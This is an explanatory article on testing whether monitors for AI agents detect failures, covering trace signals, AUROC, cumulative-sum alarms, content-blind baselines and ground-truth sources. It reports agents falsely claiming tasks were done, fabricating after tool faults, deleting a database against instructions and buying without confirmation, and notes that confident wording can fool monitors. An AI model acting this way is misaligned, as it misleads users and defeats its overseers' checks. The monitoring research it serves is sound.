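# How to show that a monitor for AI agents detects the failures that matter

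## What agent monitors record and what they are meant to detect

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by writing text and taking actions such as looking up records, editing files, sending messages and running code. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move data between business systems, often without anyone reviewing each action. An agent monitor is software that reads a record of what the agent did, computes one or more numbers from it, and raises an alarm when the numbers look wrong. Testing is needed to find out whether the monitor raises an alarm when the agent has actually failed.

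Definitions of an agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it works with little human oversight (autonomy), breaks a high-level objective into parts and makes at least three tool calls on its own (goal complexity), can change things outside the conversation (environmental interaction), and copes with vague instructions and new tasks (generality). A tool here means any program the model can call, such as a database or a payment service. The generality requirement is stricter than ordinary usage, because most researchers would also call a bot that handles only refunds an agent.

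### A run that fails silently

Take an invented case. A customer tells an online shop that a pair of headphones arrived broken and asks for the $120 back. The shop's agent goes to work:

1. The model queries the order database, which returns the order: headphones, $120, delivered nine days ago.
2. It queries the returns policy, which allows refunds within 30 days.
3. It sends the order number and the amount to the payment service. The service replies "request accepted", puts the request in a queue, and drops it a minute later because the customer's card has expired.
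4. The model writes "Your refund of $120 has been processed", and the conversation ends.

No money moves, and the customer finds out two weeks later.

This is a *run*, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final answer or stop. Each numbered item is a *step*, in which the model reads everything so far and then either calls a tool or answers. The *trace* is the stored record of the run's messages, tool calls, tool results, timings and errors. This run is a *silent failure* because it misses its goal but raises no error and ends with a normal-looking answer.

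Traces have a fairly standard structure. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for recording what software does, stores an agent's work as a tree of timed entries called spans. Its *Inside the LLM Call* describes one span for the whole run, with a span beneath it for each model call and each tool call. The headphones run would produce one span for the run, four for model calls and three for tool calls. Each model-call span records the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and why the model stopped. The project's draft standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, requires an error type only when an operation ends in an error, so that field would be empty here. Message text is optional, and the software omits it by default because it can contain sensitive data. A default trace of the headphones run would therefore include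 timings, token counts and a last model call that ended normally, but neither the payment service's reply nor the sentence that promises the refund.

Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten show users detailed traces of the agent's actions, while twelve offer either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a rate limit.

Runs like the one in the invented example are common in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. A program had compared the environment's final state in each run with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs had failed this check. In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent claimed in its closing message that the job was complete. In another 753, the agent said it could not finish or handed the customer to a human. The rest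 fitted neither group.

Published studies also report cases like the payment service's misleading reply. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found tool responses that look successful but do not answer the request in 15 real services. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of the runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. The agent typically accepted the bad data when it first received it, before any retry that might have appeared in the trace. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes the same problem outside the laboratory. In a personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests, the model turned error messages into fluent, plausible content and delivered it to the user.

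### What a monitor can compute

A *signal* is any quantity that software can compute from a trace or the model's internal states and that is supposed to indicate failure. A *monitor* is a procedure that turns one or more signals into a score or an alarm. Signals fall into five families.

Operational signals (latency, cost and error counts) come from ordinary server monitoring. A practitioners' post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation recommends an alert whenever a session costs more than some multiple of that agent's recent average.

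Behavioural signals describe the pattern of an agent's actions. Several identical tool calls in a row suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop, and many retries suggest that something keeps blocking it.

For textual signals, software can convert the text of each step into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and use it to measure how far the agent has drifted from the wording of its task. It can also look for words that suggest a failure. For example, Advani trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in agent runs to detect false claims of completion.

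Internal signals come from activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between its input and output. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scores each step by how far its activations lie from normal. This method needs access to the model itself, which companies that rent a model over the internet do not have. Dubey (2026) builds monitors for those companies in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, but concedes that anyone who has that access will do better with activations.

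The last family consists of verdicts from a second model, usually called an LLM judge. The judge reads the trace and assesses whether the agent completed its task, often giving a confidence level. Every verdict requires another model call, and according to Dubey, judging every step costs more than running the agent.

The headphones run shows almost no sign of failure in the operational and behavioural families, because nothing in it was slow, expensive or repeated. A judge could catch the failure only by flagging the words "request accepted" as doubtful.

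### Three kinds of failure

In the headphones run, the agent did not do the task. Whether anyone detects even this plain kind of failure depends on what they check. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the agents' code passed its tests but contained security flaws. A monitor that used those tests as its standard would count all 170 as successes.

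An agent can also complete a task in an unacceptable way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference unprompted. No harm resulted because the caller was the real account holder, but someone who guessed a reference could change another person's booking in the same way. Such runs may be very common. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes.

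Monitors are also meant to detect unauthorised or harmful actions. Rabanser and colleagues describe two from 2025. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without the user's confirmation. Such actions can result from a blunder or from misalignment, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its users want. The database owner loses the same data either way, but the cause matters for monitoring because a misaligned model might also act to avoid detection.

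These kinds overlap. An agent can change a customer's booking as asked but also delete a database while doing so, and a check on whether the booking changed will pass that run.

Failures also differ greatly in how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents and overwrites a configuration file that takes engineers hours to rebuild. They are equally accurate, but nobody would treat them as interchangeable. The paper's safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. These weights are still rather lenient on severe violations. An agent with ten low-severity violations in 100 runs scores 0.975, slightly worse than the 0.98 for an agent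 with two high-severity ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average and treat it as a hard constraint, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

A monitor's overall detection rate can hide which failures it misses. If it catches 95 of every 100 failures, but the five it misses are the ones where the agent deleted data, it has missed most of what its owner needed it to catch.

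### Measuring a monitor on 100 runs

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs and ten of them fail. The share of runs that fail, here 10%, is the *base rate*. Suppose also that somebody has established which ten without relying on the monitor, which is often the hardest part of the exercise. The monitor's alarms fall like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
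| Successful runs | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All runs | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose an agent fails on 10 of 100 runs, and its monitor raises an alarm on 8 of the failed runs and 9 of the successful ones. *Recall* is the share of failed runs on which the monitor raises an alarm (8 of 10, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful runs on which it raises one (9 of 90, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of alarms that are raised on failed runs (8 of 17, or 47%). A person who investigates every alarm therefore wastes slightly more than half of the effort on successful runs, and this share grows quickly as failures become rarer.

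All three numbers depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To compute it, pair every failed run with every successful run and count how often the failed one scores higher:

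$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs where the failed run scores higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{failed runs} \times \text{successful runs}}$$

The table gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. If the only score is alarm or no alarm, the failed run scores higher in 8 × 81 = 648 of them and ties in 234. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (648 + 117) / 900 = 0.85.

A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. When Dubey applied a monitor to 1,882 runs from another project, it ranked them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. At a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs, it caught fewer than 5% of the failures. None of the four measures reflects severity, so every figure would be the same whether the two missed runs in the table each misnamed a folder or each deleted a database.

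### From step scores to an alarm

Many signals produce a score at each step, and the monitor must turn these scores into one decision about the run. The simplest rule takes the highest score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares this rule with alternatives. The rule was chosen in advance because one very odd step is enough to make a whole run abnormal, but it was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. It worked well on agent tasks, where a single step at which the agent gives up tends to dominate the scores. On arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer makes several steps mildly abnormal, combining a few high scores worked better.

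Mild but persistent trouble is what the running-sum alarm is for. Its usual name is CUSUM, for cumulative sum, and it dates from factory quality control in the 1950s. The monitor keeps a total $W$, which starts at zero. At each step it adds the new score and subtracts a fixed allowance, the amount of oddness it tolerates per step. If the total would go below zero, the monitor sets it to zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \text{score}_t - \text{allowance})$$

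With an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2, a five-step run might go like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| $W$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |

The total crosses the threshold at step 5, although no single score exceeds 2. The low score at step 4 reduces the total but doesn't erase the earlier evidence. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of healthy steps can't push it so low that it hides a later failure.

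Dubey's monitors use a small model, fitted only on healthy runs, to predict an agent's next step, and they score the step by the size of the prediction error. Each monitor keeps separate totals for the agent's text, its uncertainty about its own words, and its actions, and raises an alarm when the highest total crosses a threshold. Dubey sets the threshold from the peaks that healthy runs reach, so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, would trigger the alarm.

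A monitor with memory needs time to accumulate evidence, though. Dubey injected a fault into each of 1,002 runs, and the monitor with memory detected more failures than one that judged each step separately. Its lead was 40 percentage points when at least nine steps remained after the fault began, but only 9 points when three or fewer remained. In the headphones run, only one step remains after the payment service gives its misleading reply at step 3.

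### The question as researchers posed it in February 2026

In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. In their research agenda, they ask which real-time signals best predict that a run is about to fail, and name uncertainty estimates, anomaly scores and patterns of tool errors as candidates. They also ask how reliable the monitors themselves are. Their study excludes misalignment and deliberate attacks, but both questions apply equally to monitors for unauthorised actions and monitors for mistaken refunds.

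The second question is difficult because a monitor built from a language model has the same kinds of weakness as the agent it supervises. Fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but cover few unforeseen failures. Rabanser and colleagues want monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. A judge that reads only the trace of the headphones run does not meet that standard, because its evidence includes the same "request accepted" message that misled the agent. Querying the payment service's records a few minutes later would show that no refund exists.

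## The difference between a computable signal and a valid one

Software can compute a step count, a cost or a judge's verdict for every run. It can also count the vowels in the transcript. To call a signal *valid* for monitoring is to make a chain of six claims about it, each of which usually takes more evidence than the one before:

1. Software can compute the signal.
2. The signal varies between runs.
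3. It goes with failure, where somebody has established failure independently of the monitor.
4. It adds something to a *content-blind rule*, a trivial predictor that uses only length or position and reads nothing of what the agent did.
5. It does so in the setting of use, with the operator's own agent, tasks and users.
6. Acting on its alarms leads to better outcomes than ignoring them.

Software can count the vowels in a transcript, and the count varies between transcripts. It probably correlates with failure too, because long transcripts contain more vowels and, in many collections of runs, long runs fail more often. The vowel count fails only when compared with a rule that ignores what the transcript says, such as one based on length, because it is just a crude measure of length.

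Medicine has a similar chain. *Criteria for evaluation of novel markers of cardiovascular risk* (Hlatky, Greenland and colleagues, 2009) sets out the American Heart Association's standards for new markers of heart disease. According to *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, a 2026 review, those standards call for, in order, a proof of concept, prospective validation in independent populations, evidence that the marker adds to the standard ones, effects on treatment and outcomes, and cost-effectiveness. The review warns that neither an association nor a better separation of high-risk from low-risk patients shows that a test is useful.

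### Criterion and construct validity

Psychologists met the same problem with personality and aptitude tests. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes ways of defending a score. In *criterion* validation, the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of whatever the test should predict, and correlates the two. The paper's example is an employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks. The employer doesn't care about skill with blocks, but the score may predict something that matters on the job.

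*Construct* validation is needed when someone interprets a score as a measure of an underlying attribute, such as anxiety, that has no definitive measure. The investigator then has to rule out other explanations for the score. Scores on an anxiety test should agree with other signs of anxiety and should not reflect academic ambition instead.

A monitor's signal has criterion validity if it ranks failed runs above successful ones, with failure judged by something like the final state of a database. It has construct validity as a measure of "the agent has lost track of its task" only if more mundane explanations, such as the length of the task, cannot account for it. Cronbach and Meehl give an example from intelligence testing. Test designers choose items that older children answer better, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. A failure score that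 correlated as strongly with run length would be suspect for the same reason. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies these distinctions to the evaluation of AI agents and finds that construct validity has received little attention there.

### A corpus with known outcomes

The most thorough attempt to test agent monitors against trivial rules is *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Ramesh Arvind Naagarajan and Stefan Streif of Chemnitz University of Technology. They built their corpus on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or online shop. τ-bench compares the final state of the database with the state the task required, so an agent gets no credit for a convincing final message.

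The main batch has 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, with Qwen2.5-32B, also an open model, playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 46 of 200 airline runs and 18 of 460 retail runs, leaving 596 failures.

Naagarajan and Streif also looked for the point where each failed run went wrong. Every τ-bench task comes with a list of the correct changes to the database. They applied those changes to a fresh copy of the database to get the target state. Then they replayed each failed run up to every point, applied the correct changes from there, and checked whether the database could still reach the target. If the target became unreachable, they called the action responsible the *decisive step*.

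Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contain an irreparable action: 56 of 154 on airline tasks and 10 of 442 on retail. In the other 530, the agent did nothing irreparable but stopped with the task undone. In one typical run from a smaller batch, a larger Llama model looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to the reservation. There was no error, and the hand-off was courteous. For such *omissions*, the decisive step in the corpus is, purely by convention, the point where the agent gave up.

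The agent in this corpus fails 90% of its runs, mostly by giving up, so the corpus mainly provides evidence about that kind of failure, and a company would not deploy such an agent. The same researchers also replayed failed runs by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, on the benchmark's successor. They found a decisive step in 63% of the retail failures and 87% of the telecom support failures.

### A judge that calls nearly every run a failure

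Companies often use an LLM judge as their monitor. Naagarajan and Streif gave each of the 660 transcripts to Mistral-Small-24B and had it score from 0 to 100 how likely the run was to have failed. The model scored 640 runs at 100 and the other 20 at 0.

Some of the resulting numbers look excellent. The judge flagged 576 of the 596 failures, a recall of 97%, and 576 of its 640 alarms were correct, a precision of 90%. But it also flagged all 64 successes, so its false-alarm rate was 100%, and the only runs it cleared were failures. Its precision merely reflects the fact that 90% of all the runs failed. AUROC exposes the problem. The 576 flagged failures tie with every success, and the 20 cleared failures lose to every success:

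$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(576 \times 64)}{596 \times 64} = 0.483$$

This signal barely varies, so a fairer test would let it vary. In a second version, the same model gave a yes-or-no verdict, and the probability it assigned to "failed" became the score. The scores took 642 distinct values across 660 runs but still did not predict failure. The AUROC fell to 0.433, and on average the judge gave successful runs a slightly higher probability of failure (0.955) than failed ones (0.937).

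The likely reason is that the transcript often doesn't show whether the run succeeded. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end in the same hand-off as a failed one.

Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on customer-service runs, asking them to separate false claims of success from real successes. The best combination reached an AUROC of 0.64. Giving the judges the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never saw, did not help. The judges responded to tone, rating runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may read transcripts more sceptically, but they would still need some way to look at the database.

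### A cost alarm that fires on difficult tasks

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's post recommends an alert whenever a session costs more than some multiple of the agent's recent average. Cost is easy to compute, varies a great deal, and probably correlates with failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks. For every agent, failed runs took more steps than successful ones, by 14% to 112%, and more steps generally mean a bigger bill.

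Cost is itself close to a content-blind rule. It measures how long the agent worked, which is also why token count is a natural baseline for agents that operate a computer. Hard tasks take longer whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail on them more often, so cost and failure rise together even if cost doesn't indicate how a particular run is going. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks. A cost alarm would therefore fire on many runs in which the agent was solving a difficult problem.

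### Beating a rule that reads nothing

In 1884, John Finley, a sergeant who issued tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the United States, reported that 96.6% of them were correct. *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) recounts how a critic named Gilbert soon pointed out that a trivial rule, always forecasting "no tornado", would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Only 51 of the 2,803 forecasts concerned a region where a tornado then appeared.

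Finley did have some skill, though. He forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised false alarms in only 2.6% of the other cases, whereas always forecasting no tornado would have caught none. The comparison with this trivial rule showed that accuracy was the wrong measure for rare events.

Recent research on hallucination, where a model makes up facts, has found a similar problem. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. A simple comparison of the two answers' wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these. The comparison reads the text, so it isn't strictly content-blind, but it uses no information from the model. On the two collections where models had answered freely, most methods scored near chance. Two classifiers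 trained on activations reached about 0.91 on one of those collections, but no method got above 0.57 on the other. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the length of an answer alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods do, or better.

One example for agents comes from *attribution*, the task of naming the step at which a failed run went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step, using 183 failed runs by two Llama models. The rule was correct for 67% of the larger model's airline runs, 88% of the smaller model's airline runs and 96% of the smaller model's retail runs. A method that picks the step with the most unusual activations was correct for 31%, 53% and 12%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge that could read the whole run, also did worse than the rule in all three groups.

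The rule does so well because of how the failures were labeled. Most are omissions, and by convention the "correct" answer for an omission is the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In addition, 14 of the smaller model's 34 failed airline runs have only one step, so naming the last step is always correct for those runs. The convention also explains part of the judges' poor results. When another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, was told that the give-up point counts as decisive, its accuracy on the smaller model's airline runs rose from 41% to 85%, still just below the rule's 88%.

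On 38 failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, and random guessing was right 42.5% of the time. Random guessing does well here because the runs are short. With only 38 runs, the difference is too small to show that the rule is better than guessing.

The proposed correction is to stop reporting accuracy by itself and report the gain over the best content-blind rule:

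$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best content-blind rule}$$

To test an attribution method, an evaluator first scores a random guess and three simple rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The evaluator picks the best of the three rules on a random half of the runs and measures its accuracy on the other half, so that the selection doesn't inflate its score, and repeats this over many random splits. The evaluator then subtracts that accuracy from the method's and computes an interval and a significance test for the difference. If there are many methods or datasets, the significance threshold should be stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

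Naagarajan and Streif applied this to Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents in which each run has a labelled mistake. On its 126 runs by automatically generated teams, always naming the first step is correct 15.9% of the time. RAFFLES, a published attribution system, scores 51.6%, a gain of 35.7 points that holds in every check. The benchmark's own best result was 25.4%, a gain of 9.5 points whose interval includes zero. Always naming the second step, regardless of what the run contains, scores 26.0%, slightly higher than the benchmark's best result.

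The last comparison also shows a weakness of the correction. A positive gain proves only that a method beats the rules included in the comparison, and a larger set of rules is harder to beat. A method with zero gain may still use the content of the run but do no better than a very strong positional rule.

### The detection results

The same comparison applies to the more basic job of deciding whether a run failed. These are the AUROCs of five signals on the 660 runs:

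| Signal | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Zero-shot judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The internal-state signal and the text embedding both measure distance from successful runs, so neither needs examples of failure. "Zero-shot" means the judge received no worked examples.

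Internal states score highest, and their gain of 0.147 over transcript length is statistically solid. But the study's own standard requires comparison with the best content-blind rule, which in this table is step count. Over step count, the gain shrinks to 0.071. It is 0.209 on retail tasks but close to zero (0.014) on airline tasks. The tests fixed in advance compared internal states with transcript length and the text embedding, so they don't settle whether the advantage over step count is real.

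The separate columns for each domain are a better guide than the column for both domains. Most of the successes are airline runs and most of the failures are retail runs, so 53% of the pairs behind each pooled AUROC compare a failed retail run with a successful airline run. Any signal that differs between airline and retail conversations will change the pooled AUROC, even if it is unrelated to failure. This may be why the text embedding scores 0.551 overall but 0.694 and 0.612 within the two domains.

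A further check removes the influence of length statistically by fitting each score to transcript length and keeping only what length could not explain. This lowered the internal signal's AUROC from 0.787 to 0.679. Some of the signal's power therefore came from length, but a good part did not, which is the kind of evidence construct validation requires.

Detectors that look for unusual patterns of action did less well. An agent that gives up early has no reason to repeat its tool calls, and a detector that searches for repeated calls found them in only 27% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones.

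The advantage of internal states is also less general than it appears in the table. Seven further tests used arithmetic and financial questions, where a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Internal states beat transcript length in four, tied in one and lost in two. One of the losses, 0.65 against 0.76, comes from only 100 runs, but the other comes from 300.

### The setting of use

*From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility*, a 2026 review of six medical tests, recommends validating a test in the population that will take it rather than in a convenient group of patients. For agent monitors, that population can change in ways that are easy to overlook.

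Many failed runs in the τ-bench corpus contain at least one error message from a tool, but a company that already logs tool errors needs a monitor for the other failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore dropped every run with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes from several batches. Internal states then had an AUROC of 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720. The text embedding scored 0.582, with an interval that includes 0.5, the chance level. They call 0.624 the "honest headline" for failures with no surface sign. The headphones refund that silently disappeared is one of these failures, because the payment service's reply looked like a success.

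Scores can also change when a different model plays the customer. In an earlier batch, with GPT-4o as the customer, the text embedding scored 0.805, slightly ahead of internal states at 0.781. When Qwen2.5-32B replaced GPT-4o and the agent's settings stayed the same, the text embedding fell to 0.547, while internal states scored 0.810. The embedding covers only the agent's own messages, so the customer's wording presumably affects the score by changing what the agent writes. The batches contain only 21 and 13 successes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of about 0.26 is hard to dismiss. A text monitor tuned on simulated conversations may be responding largely to the simulator, and real customers differ from both models.

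A signal can also depend on the subject of the conversation. Advani's word-based classifiers detected false claims of success with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they had not seen. When they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the other way round, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, because they had learned the vocabulary of one business. Confident wording can mislead them too. In a preliminary test, Advani took closing messages in which agents had admitted failure and rewrote them to sound confident. This reversed the verdicts of classifiers and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent that had learned to sound successful would have a similar effect, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

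A signal can pass all of these checks and still be useless if nobody can do anything helpful when the alarm sounds. Stephenson makes this distinction for weather forecasts, which have *skill* if they are associated with the actual weather and *value* if someone is better off for having them. Neither guarantees the other, so the last link in the chain is not strictly logical. An alarm that only counts steps adds nothing to a content-blind rule, but it might still save an operator money.

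### Does a monitor need to know why its signal works?

An operator could object that much of this is unnecessary, because a monitor only has to predict failure and can do that without a known mechanism. If long runs fail more often, the operator can flag long runs without explaining why they fail. The employer with the block test reasons the same way, and Cronbach and Meehl see nothing wrong with it. If test X predicts outcome Y, the correlation and the conditions under which the investigator obtained it fully describe the test's predictive validity.

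A signal can predict failure under some conditions and not others. On the airline runs, transcript length predicts failure quite well, with an AUROC of 0.740. A company that saw this figure might install a length alarm on its retail agent too. There the AUROC is 0.456, and failed runs are if anything slightly shorter than successful ones, even though the agent, the benchmark and the scoring are the same. According to Naagarajan and Streif, failing airline agents work longer before giving up, and this pattern is missing on retail tasks. The company would have known to check for the pattern if it had understood why length worked on airline tasks, but the correlation alone gave it no reason to.

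The retail figure comes from only 18 successful runs. Its 95% interval is about 0.32 to 0.60 by the usual approximation, which treats the runs as independent. The drop from 0.740 is therefore well established, but a reversal is not, so it is safer to say that the signal disappears. The coding study by Mehtiyev and Assunção gives stronger evidence of a reversal, since a pattern as lopsided as 263 of 416 tasks would almost never arise by chance. There, too, the direction of the signal depends on whether the task or the agent varies.

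Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counsellor who has to forecast behaviour in new situations, where nobody has measured the correlation between test scores and behaviour, must rely on some general idea of what the test measures. Operators of AI agents also face new situations whenever they add a product, change the model or attract a different kind of customer.

The objection still holds when a deployment changes little. A company that runs one agent on airline bookings, has steady traffic and regularly checks outcomes against the database could just count steps. Counting steps gives an AUROC of 0.769 on the airline runs, compared with 0.783 for a method that needs access to the model's activations. Getting that access for a gain of 0.014 would make little sense.

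The same is true of the internal signal, which nobody can explain. Naagarajan and Streif fitted eighteen sparse dictionaries, which break activations into simpler components, and found almost no component that was active in failing steps and inactive in successful ones. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole network. The reason to trust it is that it performed about equally well on airline and retail tasks and with two different simulated customers. An operator can accept an unexplained correlation that has held in several settings, provided the next setting resembles them.

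When the setting changes, refitting a classifier can sometimes improve its performance even if no one understands why its signal works. In Advani's experiments, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the transferred word-based classifier back up from about 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83. To label those examples, someone has to establish what happened in each run.

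## Ground truth: deciding which runs failed

Ground truth, in a test of a monitor, is a judgement of whether a run failed that somebody reached without relying on the monitor. An operator can get it from six sources, which differ in cost and in the failures they miss:

| Source | What it can establish | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Whether the world ended up in the right state | Somebody must specify the right state | Correct results reached by a forbidden route |
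| Human annotation | What went wrong, and often where | Expert time, up to half an hour per reading | Anything the trace doesn't contain |
| Incident report | That real harm occurred, and how much | An investigation | Failures nobody noticed or reported |
| User complaint | That a user was unhappy | Little, but it arrives late | Errors that users overlook or profit from |
| Agent's own report | What the agent claimed | Almost nothing | Every failure the agent doesn't admit |
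| LLM judge | Whether the trace looks like a success | One model call per run | Failures that look like successes |

### Outcome checks

An outcome check examines the state of the environment after the run. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and coding benchmarks run tests that the agent never saw. For the headphones refund, the check would query the payment service to see whether a refund was issued.

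A check that runs too early can miss a failure. The payment service dropped the refund request a minute after accepting it, so a check that ran immediately would have found the request in the queue and might have passed the run.

Benchmark designers write down the correct final state for every task in advance. A live shop has no such list for its customers' requests, but it can check narrower rules, such as that every refund promised in a message appears in the payment records. This rule would catch the headphones failure, but it would miss a run in which the agent promised and paid a refund for the wrong item.

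A check of the final state also passes runs that break procedure, such as the one in which the airline agent skipped the identity check. Catching these runs requires a second check, of the steps the agent took. A program can often do this too, by searching the trace for an identity check before the first change to a booking. If a customer only asks a question, the agent's answer doesn't change the database, so comparing databases can't reveal a wrong answer.

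### Incidents, complaints and the agent's own word

Incident reports, like those about the deleted Replit database and the unwanted eggs, are good evidence that an agent caused harm. They are poor evidence of how often it fails, because a company with three reports knows only that its agent failed at least three times. Complaints are more common, but they arrive late and are mostly about errors that hurt the customer. The headphones customer complains after two weeks, and a customer who receives the same refund twice probably never complains.

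The agent's own report is the easiest label to collect, but it sometimes contains no information. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. In the published runs that Advani analysed, two of the four agent designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 of their reports.

*Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies on a report of this kind. It tests whether signals that are easy to compute, such as a warning about repeated actions, can reveal early that a run is wasting computation. A team of three agents answered 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. One agent, the orchestrator, directed the other two and decided whether the final answer was usable. It marked 98 answers as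 usable, and the other 67 runs counted as failures.

Li and colleagues say that "usable" doesn't mean correct. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare 30 of the usable answers with the benchmark's reference answers, and it accepted only 12: six of ten at the easiest level, four of ten at the middle level and two of ten at the hardest. If the rates at each level hold for all 98 usable answers, about 55 of them were wrong, and the agents failed on roughly 122 questions rather than 67.

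Warnings of any kind had a correlation of 0.55 with an unusable outcome. Some of this is built in, because a run could end when the software detected a loop, so the same loop produced both the warning and the failure. A measure of how closely the answer resembles the collected evidence had a correlation of 0.59 with usability. Some of that is built in too, because a run that ends without an answer is labelled unusable and also has little or nothing to compare with the evidence. The only check of this measure against a separate judgement of whether the evidence supported the answer covered ten runs. The correlation there was 0.43, and the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.83.

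### Human annotation and the MAST taxonomy

People can record how a run failed as well as whether it failed. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six experts spent more than 20 hours each reading 150 traces from teams of agents. They sorted what went wrong into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes, such as stopping too early or not verifying a result.

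Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. They labelled 15 traces over three rounds and revised the definitions between rounds. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

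When failures are rare, raw agreement between annotators can be high by chance. If two annotators each mark 10% of runs as failed, they would be expected to agree on 82% of runs by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it was measured on 15 traces, and the annotators had worked on the definitions together. Kappa was also fairly high, at 0.79, on agent systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy.

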